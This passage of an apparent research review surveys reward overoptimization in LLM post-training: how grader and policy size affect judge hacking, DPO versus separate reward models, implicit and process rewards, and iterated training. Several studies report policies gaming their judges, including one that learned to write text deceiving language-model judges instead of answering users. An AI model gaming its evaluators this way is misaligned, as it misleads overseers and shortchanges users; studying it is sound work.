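Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained judges from a different family, Qwen3, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Among judges that gave a score without reasoning, larger ones generally raised the policy's peak gold score and delayed its decline. But every policy's gold score had fallen severely by the end of training, while most policies earned the top score from the judge used to train them. A KL penalty did not prevent this.

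*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, even after a correction for style. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but response length was much steadier with the largest. Accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, but results on code differed by less than 1%.

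*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found a less consistent benefit. A 32-billion-parameter reward model led to better results in mathematics, science and code than a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model led to better results on AlignBench, which tests how well a model serves users. The paper suggests that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

### Larger policies under the same grader

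Enlarging the policy hardly changed overoptimization for Gao and colleagues, who compared two sizes. More recent experiments have extended the range.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The larger policies wrote better answers by the checkers' standards, but the share of new credit that the checkers unanimously rejected was similar at every policy size. It started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

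Changing the verifier had a much larger effect. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this shows the value of a more accurate verifier but not the effect of its parameter count.

In experiments with images, larger policies exploited the reward less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Fixed rules assigned the reward, so the grader was the same for every policy. One set of rules scored only the form of the output, and another also compared it with a reference answer. The table gives the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

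| Policy size | Rules for form only | Rules that also check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Scale reduced the exploitation but did not end it. With the form-only rules, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest policy's responses as worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. Larger models may also have had fewer faults to begin with. Changes in average quality are clearer evidence that the reward was responsible. Under the form-only rules, quality fell by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion. When the reward checked the answer, the smallest model's quality instead rose by 0.21 points.

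Only one result, from the creative-writing experiments, supports a limit on relative capacity. Under a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the gold ratings of policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130. After the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked, its rating from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501 (on a separate scale from the scores above).

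Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say they cannot identify the cause from their data. A larger policy may also move further from its reference model with each step, so it could peak at an earlier step but at the same KL divergence. The surviving KL records are too uncertain to show whether this happened. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, and under Answer-Only judges it peaked as late as the others.

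### Separating the grader's size from the gap

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, directly compared the two meanings of capacity. The study used reinforcement learning to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. A frozen judge decided whether each solution looked correct, without seeing a reference answer. The table shows how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen by steps 101 to 150. A score of 0 means that the judge accepted wrong answers no more often than at the start, and a score of 1 means that it accepted all of them.

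| Judge | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.67 | not tested |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.99 | not tested |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.85 | not tested |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit. Tripling the policy's size made much less difference. The most informative comparison is between the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. The first judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, and the second has 4.9 times as many. If relative capacity were the limit, the first judge should take at least as long to exploit. But its policy reached a score of 0.3 in about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger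 policy.

Wang also tried a judge smaller than the policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and found no sign that it was fooled more often than a judge of the policy's own size. Both were fooled almost completely, which left little room for a difference.

Across families, a judge's size predicted the outcome poorly. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85. How well a judge separated right from wrong answers before training was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and policy. Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to rule out some influence of the gap between judge and policy. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the usual rise and fall in quality, because the policies' accuracy on new problems stayed level or fell with no detectable gain first.

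### Why the results disagree

The results differ most between summaries, where a larger grader didn't help, and stories, where it helped a great deal. This may be because a small model can probably check whether a summary covers a post's main points, while the qualities that earn a story votes are harder to identify. That explanation is conjecture, since no experiment has compared the two tasks with the same graders and training method. The experiments that used several benchmarks confirm that the benefit depends on what is measured, but the tasks that benefit differ from one experiment to another. Code improved with a larger reward model in *Does RLHF Scale?* but hardly at all in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

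Optimization pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. Best-of-N chose among similar samples from a fixed policy, whereas online DPO changed the policy over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a larger judge over the course of training and found that part of the effect was a later decline, which a short test or one with little optimization would miss. But nobody has optimized policies much harder against the summarization reward models.

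The kind of judge clearly matters, since judges of equal size gave very different results both in the creative-writing runs and in Wang's. It is less clear what makes a judge good, because two of the studies had conflicting results for reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues usually got worse policies with them, while Liu and colleagues got policies with far higher gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge outperformed a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, although the smaller judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often on held-out responses.

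The choice of gold reward may explain the reversal. In the creative-writing study, the gold judge gave its verdict without reasoning, and judges that also skipped reasoning did best. In the other study, the gold judge reasoned, and the successful judges had learned to imitate its written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did not succeed. A judge may train policies that score well with the gold judge partly because the two judges share weaknesses. Neither team tested this idea, but Liu and colleagues found a strong hint of it in the responses. Their highest-scoring policy had learned to write text that deceives language-model judges instead of doing what the user asked.

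It is well established that the choice of gold standard can reverse a result. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models compare a trained medical policy with its starting model. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but the same models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged the answers freely.

### An experiment that could decide

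A decisive experiment would pair each of several policy sizes with each of several grader sizes, from graders much smaller than the policies to much larger ones. All the graders would come from one model family and train on the same preference pairs. Each policy would train by online DPO, with several random seeds, until its quality clearly fell, and quality would be plotted against KL divergence instead of training steps. If the limit is the grader's capacity relative to the policy's, enlarging the policy under a fixed grader should make quality peak at a lower KL divergence. If the limit is the grader's absolute capacity, the peak should stay where it is as the policy grows and move to a higher KL divergence only when the grader grows.

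Some of the large graders should be trained on fewer pairs, so that their accuracy on held-out pairs matches that of the small ones. If the policies trained against them still peaked later, grader size would have an effect that accuracy doesn't capture. Running the whole grid on both summaries and stories, over the same range of KL divergence, would separate the effect of the task from that of optimization pressure. People should judge at least a sample of the responses from before and after each peak, since every gold judge in these experiments was a model that a policy might learn to fool.

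## Whether a separate grader of the same size does better

In DPO, one network serves as both policy and grader, while two-stage training uses a separate network for each. If the grader's size were the limit, a separate grader of the same size as the policy should not improve the results. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods reach the same policy under idealized conditions, but in their experiments the separate grader produced clearly better policies.

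### When the two methods must agree

The theorem is easiest to follow without a reference model. The reward of a response is then log π(y | x), and direct fitting searches for the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the recorded choices. Two-stage training first fits a reward model to the same choices, then searches for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability.

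Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policies' log-probabilities, and that every search finds its exact optimum. The first stage then minimizes the same loss over the same set of functions as direct fitting does, so it finds the reward log π̂, where π̂ is the directly fitted policy. For any policy q, the second stage's objective becomes

average over q of log π̂ + entropy of q = −KL(q ‖ π̂)

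This quantity is largest when q equals π̂, so the second stage ends at the same policy that direct fitting finds in one step. The same cancellation makes every DPO policy optimal for its own implicit reward.

Adding a reference model requires another assumption, because the target of the second stage is then a policy proportional to π̂ times π_ref, which a real network may be unable to represent. The theorem therefore assumes that the policy network can represent the policies that fit best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference model.

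The theorem holds regardless of how many comparisons the dataset contains or which responses they cover, so a poor dataset leads both methods to the same poor policies. When many policies fit the data equally well, however, the theorem guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions, and they may still reach different ones.

### The experiment that departs from the theorem

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries to see whether the methods agree in practice. They started the policy and an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained both on the same human preferences. The reward model differed from the policy only in its output layer.

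They then ran online DPO. Before the training round began, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Online and offline runs used the same loss and settings, and the team tuned offline DPO carefully enough to beat the scores in earlier work.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's summary to the one written by a person. Each setting had three random seeds.

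| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of updates. The evaluation used 600 posts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The separate grader also improved policies that DPO had already trained, although the grader had learned from the same preferences. At 1.4 billion parameters, the improvement was almost 10 points, compared with 2.5 for a second epoch of offline DPO.

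Two-stage training uses twice as many parameters in total because it has both a policy and a grader, but that doesn't explain its advantage. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a grader of the same size reached 56.1% or 59.3%, depending on where it started, while a single 2.8-billion-parameter network trained with offline DPO reached 54.9%.

The policies might also have learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences. To check this without using GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues scored the policies on how well they fit the human preferences, with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. Adding a round of online DPO to an offline DPO policy improved this score too.

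These results show how good a policy gets but little about overoptimization, because the team reported quality at the end of training instead of tracking it against KL divergence. The smaller policy was still improving in its second epoch of offline DPO, so those runs had probably not reached the point where overoptimization lowers quality.

The experiment also meets the theorem's conditions only roughly, because two networks of the same size can represent different sets of functions if one outputs a score and the other outputs next-token probabilities.

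### Three rewards on the same responses

Online DPO changes the responses as well as the grader, so its advantage could come from either change. To compare graders alone, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward from the same checkpoints: an explicit reward model, a reward equal to the policy's log-probability without a reference model, and DPO's usual log-ratio.

On held-out human preferences, the explicit reward model did best, the plain log-probability came next and DPO's reward did worst. The team then had each grader pick the best of N summaries, written by either the fine-tuned model or the offline DPO policy. As N grew, the graders' picks ranked in the same order of quality.

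The best-of-N result is the stronger evidence because it depends only on how each reward ranks the responses. The held-out loss also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and the three rewards have different scales.

Even so, the graders differed in more than the form of the reward. The team trained the explicit reward model with a learning rate ten times as high and batches half as large. They had chosen the lower rate because it gave better DPO policies, and it may not be the best rate for learning to rank. The finding that a reference model makes ranking worse also lacks support elsewhere, since removing the reference model did not change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

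Using DPO's implicit reward to pick the best of several summaries written by the DPO policy still raised the win rate, though by less than using the explicit reward model. The implicit reward can improve its own policy because that policy is optimal for the reward only at a particular β. Picking the best of many samples applies the same reward more aggressively, much as a smaller β would.

### Explanations that fall short

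*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* rejects several alternative explanations and concludes that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that people haven't judged these responses. The labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they can't add information about what people prefer. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from it.

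Swamy and colleagues also prove that samples without a grader can be useless. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) treats human-written answers as preferred and the policy's own answers as rejected. They show that a linear version of SPIN makes, on average, exactly the same updates as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Fresh samples therefore contain no new information about preferences. Training on them could still help, because a network with limited training may make better use of old information when it is attached to responses the policy itself writes.

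In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled from the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and labeled by GPT-4o, so that offline DPO also trained on the policy's own responses. From the same starting point, offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8% and online DPO reached 58.8%. The gap shrank from about 6 points to 2, which suggests that much of online DPO's original advantage came from the responses and not from the grader.

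Swamy and colleagues also used this experiment to test whether reward models can use varied comparisons that policies cannot. They considered this possible because the best explicit reward models usually train on a wide mixture of data. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn from any comparison between a route that reaches the exit and one that does not, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point. If variety explained the separate grader's advantage on summaries, the narrower dataset should have removed that advantage, but a further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy, still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

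Another candidate is the KL penalty, which offline DPO does not apply to the responses that the policy writes, as Song and colleagues pointed out. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but give four reasons why it can't be the whole explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not fully close the gap to online methods.
- SimPO performs well without any reference model.
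- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference model matters little.
- Their own online and offline runs used the same penalty.

The last reason is weak because DPO's penalty acts only through the responses in the preference pairs, and only the online runs sampled those responses from the policy, as it was at the start of each round.

Offline training might instead be a harder optimization problem. The loss is unlikely to be the reason, since it was the same in both cases, but extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they add no information. For example, a Sudoku is easier with more squares filled in, even though the original clues already determine the answer. If online samples helped in this way, more of them should help further. But when the team nearly tripled the number of posts used for online DPO, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to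 56.6% for the smaller policy and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

Finally, explicit reward models may generalize better to unfamiliar responses, as Lin and colleagues had found. The best-of-N results are consistent with this. However, Swamy and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why the explicit model also did better on pairs like those it had trained on. It learned the preferences better even though both networks had the same starting weights and training data.

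Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models separate responses more widely. After training on chat data, the rewards of the two responses in a new pair differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. After training on math, the gaps were 1.60 and 1.38. Wider gaps give reinforcement learning a stronger signal, but they can't explain the results on summaries, because online DPO used only the ranking of the responses and not the size of the gap.

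### A reward may be simpler than the policy that satisfies it

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation that starts from the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. DPO requires a single network to produce answers and check them.

As Shi and colleagues also argued, a policy has to estimate where each token could lead. These estimates determine the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. For a policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus, the score of token a after the text s is

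Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(x, y) )

where the sum runs over every response y that begins with s followed by a. Consider responses of two tokens, where the first is *a* or *b* and the second is *c* or *d*. The reward is 1 for *bd* and 0 for everything else. To grade a response, a reward model only has to recognize *bd*. To choose the first token, the policy has to add up what each choice could lead to, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for *a* and 1 + e = 3.72 for *b*, so it should start with *b* 65% of the time. Here each sum has only two terms. For summaries of up to 53 tokens, the number of terms is astronomical.

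A reward and a policy can be equivalent descriptions without being equally easy to learn. Every reward has an optimal policy, and every policy has an implicit reward. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only logarithms, but finding a reward's optimal policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's loss contains no explicit reward, but training still has to find the policy's scores, so Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO faces the full difficulty of learning to generate.

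The explanation also relies on a widely observed tendency of large neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Standard learning theory alone does not imply that a simpler target requires less data, because it bounds the number of examples needed by the number of functions a network might represent, and under the theorem's assumptions that number is the same for rewards and policies.

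If that tendency holds here, the first stage in effect considers only simple rewards, and the second stage can produce only policies that are optimal for them, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training is then the same as direct fitting restricted to the smaller set, as long as the policy network can represent every policy in it. They know of no practical way to restrict DPO to that set except by training a reward model first.

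Swamy and colleagues therefore say that two-stage training helps by reducing the amount of data needed. Shi and colleagues proved that it does so for a small artificial task. Much smaller reward models also pick summaries almost as well as large ones, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the reward for summaries is simple.

On this account, a DPO grader can be too small for its job when an explicit reward model of the same size is not.

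### Removing the difference on purpose

If a generation-verification gap causes the advantage, the advantage should vanish on tasks where generating is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the policy summarized each post in two words. With so few tokens, choosing the first one requires little planning. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, ranked them and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 6.3%, which offline DPO raised to 21.9% and a further round of online DPO raised to 23.2%. The online round added 8% to the gain from offline DPO, compared with 41% on full summaries.

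The result fits the explanation, but it could also have other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so the original pairs cover a larger share of them and the policy has less room to produce unfamiliar ones. The 25 samples for each post were probably also less varied, which would leave the grader less to choose from.

The other task used a more complicated true reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A perfect grader would need that human summary for every post, and a policy with access to it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and adding a round of online DPO gave 0.352. A second epoch of offline DPO reached 0.358, so the policy still had room to improve.

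This is the more informative task because the training pairs came from the fine-tuned model's own samples, as in the experiment with GPT-4o's labels. Online DPO added more than 8 points in that experiment but nothing on this task. However, the reward model may simply have learned little about ROUGE-L, since it received the post and the policy's summary but not the human one. An inaccurate grader would not have helped the policy, whether or not generating is harder than checking.

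If a separate grader helps by saving data, its advantage should also shrink as data become plentiful. Swamy and colleagues trained on various fractions of the TL;DR preferences and found that online DPO's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. (The lead of about 6 points in the table comes from a later version of the paper.) They reply that the lead should vanish only with unlimited data, and that there are still far too few human preferences for summaries to determine the best policy. That may be right, but then a constant lead can't count as evidence for the explanation.

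### Checking without being able to generate

Swamy and colleagues also use the gap to explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. They argue that an implicit reward has to learn something equivalent to a generator, while an explicit reward does not. Razin and colleagues prove that the claim about implicit rewards is false, because an implicit reward can distinguish every correct response from every incorrect one even when its policy almost never produces a correct response.

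The proof constructs such a policy. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With Z as the total before rescaling, the implicit rewards are

δ − β log Z for every correct response, and −β log Z for every incorrect one

Each correct response therefore scores exactly δ higher than each incorrect one. Since Z is greater than 1, the chance of writing a correct response has grown by a factor of less than exp(δ/β).

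For example, suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, δ is 1 and β is 0.1. The factor is about 22,000, so although the new policy ranks every pair correctly, it answers correctly at most once in about 45 million attempts, too rarely to be useful for writing answers.

Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing size. They call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response falls no faster than an inverse power of the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce a correct response. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, a policy can be a perfect grader and still not be an efficient generator.

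This is consistent with the idea that a policy has to predict where each token could lead. When correct answers are very rare, the constructed policy hardly differs from the reference model for most of a response. Its probabilities change noticeably only near the end, once the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from the text so far is no longer negligible (somewhere around one in 22,000 in the example). By then most of the answer is written, and the policy mainly has to check it.

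The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training produces one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking that each step of a proposed route follows an existing link is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that no fast method for finding such a route works on every network.

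Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on these pairs, once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one, with three random seeds.

| Measure | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
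|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | does not generate | 0 |

The implicit reward ranked new pairs slightly better than the explicit one, but its policy produced no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

### What the counterexample refutes

On Hamiltonian cycles, where generating a solution is much harder than checking one, the implicit reward was at least as accurate as the separate grader. If having to learn to generate made implicit rewards less accurate, the effect should have been especially strong there. The generation-verification gap therefore does not by itself cause poor ranking, and the lower accuracy of implicit rewards on summaries needs another explanation. Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards rely on token-level cues.

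Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may still explain why two-stage training produces better policies. They measured ranking but did not train a policy against the explicit reward model. Such a policy would probably have failed as well, because a model that never writes a correct cycle gives the grader no correct cycles to reward. The task shows that a network can rank cycles well without being able to write them, but it doesn't show that a separate grader would narrow that gap.

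The experiment also doesn't fully refute the claim about data. Both graders were nearly perfect with the number of pairs they had, so the results can't show whether the implicit reward would have needed more pairs to reach a given accuracy. Testing that would require training both on progressively smaller datasets.

A separate grader helps whichever explanation is right, but how much it helps depends on how much of the improvement comes from fresh responses. The best evidence on this is the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Both policies trained on fresh responses, and a separate grader of the same size still produced the better policy.

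Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work by autonomous agents, but have not tested this.

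## Whether updating the grader along with the policy helps

A separate grader usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so it ends up scoring responses unlike those it learned from. A team can retrain the grader as the policy changes instead of enlarging it.

In offline DPO, the grader is the same size as the policy and changes with every update. But every update uses the same recorded pairs, so the grader learns nothing new about the responses the policy now produces. Learning about those responses requires fresh samples from the policy and labels for them. The labels can come from people, a program that checks answers, another model or the grader itself.

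### A grader that labels its own data

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) present DICE, a method that starts from a model already trained with DPO. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a new preference pair. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, using a copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model. In the next round, the implicit reward is the log-ratio between the new policy and that copy.

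The method needs two corrections. The first subtracts a penalty from the implicit reward for each character, set so that winners and losers have about the same average length. Without it, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. The second draws half of each round's pairs from the original preference data, so that training doesn't rely entirely on the policy's own implicit reward.

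The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models that had already trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. Each round had 300 updates.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Offline DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| DPO on pairs the model judged when prompted | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
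| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

With the old pairs, Zephyr's win rate collapsed in the second round, while DICE kept improving both models. But DICE gained 6 to 7 points in the first round and only about 2 in the second, and the improvement did not continue beyond three rounds.

### Why the gains run out

DICE's labels depend on the model and its reference model, which both come from earlier training, so the labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Training on them can still change the policy by optimizing the same reward more strongly, as picking the best of many samples does.

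Suppose the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the implicit reward and each round fitted them perfectly. With π₀ as the starting policy and π₁ as the policy after one round,

log( π₁ / π_ref ) = 2 log( π₀ / π_ref ) + a constant for each prompt

This is the policy that the original implicit reward would give with β halved. Running k rounds has the same effect as dividing β by k + 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, one round would move the policy from (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) to (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) and raise the average true reward from 1.35 to 1.76. The average rises because the implicit reward is correct in that example. If it ranked a bad response too high, each round would make that response more likely.

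Real training differs from this ideal. DICE always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, mixes in old preference pairs, and trains a network that generalizes from one prompt to another.

The length penalty does add outside information, because the team knows that longer answers are not necessarily better. It also accounts for much of the first-round gain. For Zephyr, DICE reached 15.9% without the penalty and 13.3% without either the penalty or the old pairs, which was no better than more offline DPO. With the penalty but not the old pairs, it reached 18.9%. AlpacaEval's adjustment for length favors such a penalty, but the raw win rate also rose, from 15.4% to 19.3%.

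Chen, Liu and colleagues also report that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. The pairs came from DICE's dataset, which contains the responses the implicit reward scored highest and lowest after the length penalty. This selection favors the implicit reward, since graders tend to be more accurate when they give the two responses very different scores. The result therefore may not contradict the experiments in which explicit models ranked responses better. Lin and colleagues, who ran a similar loop with both kinds of grader, got better policies from the explicit one.

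### Rewards for each step

In mathematics and code, fresh labels are easy to get because a program can check the final answer. These labels can train a log-ratio grader without preference pairs. Let r be β times the log-ratio between the grader and a reference model. The loss is −log σ(r) for a correct response and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one.

Each token's share of the log-ratio can serve as a reward for that token. This implicit process reward scores the steps of a solution even though the labels cover only the outcome. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the approach and found that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

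The shares have a precise meaning if the grader has learned the true reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the sum over the tokens so far equals

β log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the response )

In the earlier two-token example, *bd* earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. If the reference model chooses each token with probability one half and β is 1, the grader assigns 0.26 to starting with *b* and another 0.38 to following it with *d*. It assigns −0.36 to starting with *a* and 0 to either token that follows, because the response can no longer earn the reward.

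In practice, training may not reach these values. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that the loss constrains only the total for a finished response, while reinforcement learning uses the parts. In the example, if the grader raises the probability of *b* from 50% to 95% and leaves *d* at 50%, *bd* gets the same total of 0.64, but all the credit goes to *b*. Labels for all four responses would rule this out, but real training data includes only a few of the possible responses to each prompt.

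Their remedy is to train the grader on unfinished responses too. After t tokens, the grader multiplies the average log-ratio per token so far by β and learns to predict from this value whether the finished answer was correct. They tested the trained grader on ProcessBench, where the task is to locate errors in solutions formatted differently from the training data. Scores are F1, where higher is better.

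| Model | Log-ratio, trained on whole responses | Log-ratio, trained on every prefix | Explicit token-level grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

The two log-ratio graders have the same size and form and use the same kind of outcome labels, so the improvement comes from the training target. With this target, log-ratios matched the explicit grader, which weakens the case that log-ratios are inherently poor rewards. However, the gain was smallest for the largest model.

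Rewards for single tokens remained poor predictors of correctness. Gao, Chen and colleagues completed 2,500 partial solutions, each with a different candidate for the next token, and found a correlation of only 0.02 between that token's reward and whether the completed answer was correct. Some weakness is inevitable because one token seldom decides the outcome. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise describes token-level implicit rewards as noisy and often poor at generalizing.

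### Updated and frozen graders

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses implicit process rewards. The policy and the grader start as copies of the same fine-tuned model but train as separate networks. At each step, the policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks them. The grader trains on the results, and the policy trains on the sum of the program's reward and the grader's token rewards.

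With a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME raised average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% in 240 steps. Training on the program's reward alone raised it to 36.9%. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, although each step took 28% longer.

To find out whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues trained another grader in advance on 500,000 additional responses from other models. They ran PRIME twice with this grader, once keeping it frozen and once updating it. The frozen grader was highly accurate at first at telling the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated grader became more accurate, and training with it produced a better policy.

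The grader that started as a copy of the policy performed best, even though it had not been trained as a grader beforehand and initially gave every token a reward of zero. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the grader and the policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between the grader and the responses it scores.

Updating can also make a grader worse. When Gao, Chen and colleagues updated their grader on a 1-billion-parameter policy's latest responses without further precautions, the grader's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen grader. The labels were correct but unbalanced, because a policy gets most easy problems right and most hard ones wrong. A grader can fit such labels largely by learning how hard each problem is, which doesn't help it compare two solutions to the same problem.

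They fixed this by adjusting for each problem's success rate and giving more weight to the rarer outcome. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.2 and each incorrect one 0.8, so correct and incorrect solutions have equal total weight. With these changes, updating the grader worked better than freezing it. PRIME may have avoided the collapse because it drops problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

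The benefit of PRIME itself was less consistent in Gao, Chen and colleagues' experiments. Compared with the program's reward alone, PRIME raised average accuracy on two Qwen3 models (from 14.5% to 15.2% and from 33.5% to 34.4%) but lowered it on two Llama models (from 4.2% to 3.9% and from 9.8% to 9.2%). Their own full method did better than both approaches on all four models.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps. It trains the grader with DPO's loss on pairs of attempts, using the previous policy as the reference model, and the grader gives one reward per action.

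### What happens over many rounds

Even perfectly accurate new labels don't guarantee that repeated training will settle on a good policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what happens when IPO runs for many rounds on a single prompt with a fixed set of responses. In each round, the next policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( 2w(y) / β )

where w(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Both the reference model and the sampling distribution can follow the policy from round to round.

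If 73% of people prefer the first of two responses, the starting policy is uniform and β is 1, one round of training gives the first response a probability of 61%. If the reference model stays fixed, later rounds don't change this. If each new policy becomes the next reference model, every round adds the same amount to the log-odds, and the first response reaches 99% after ten rounds. With more rounds, the probability of the second response approaches zero, although 27% of people prefer it.

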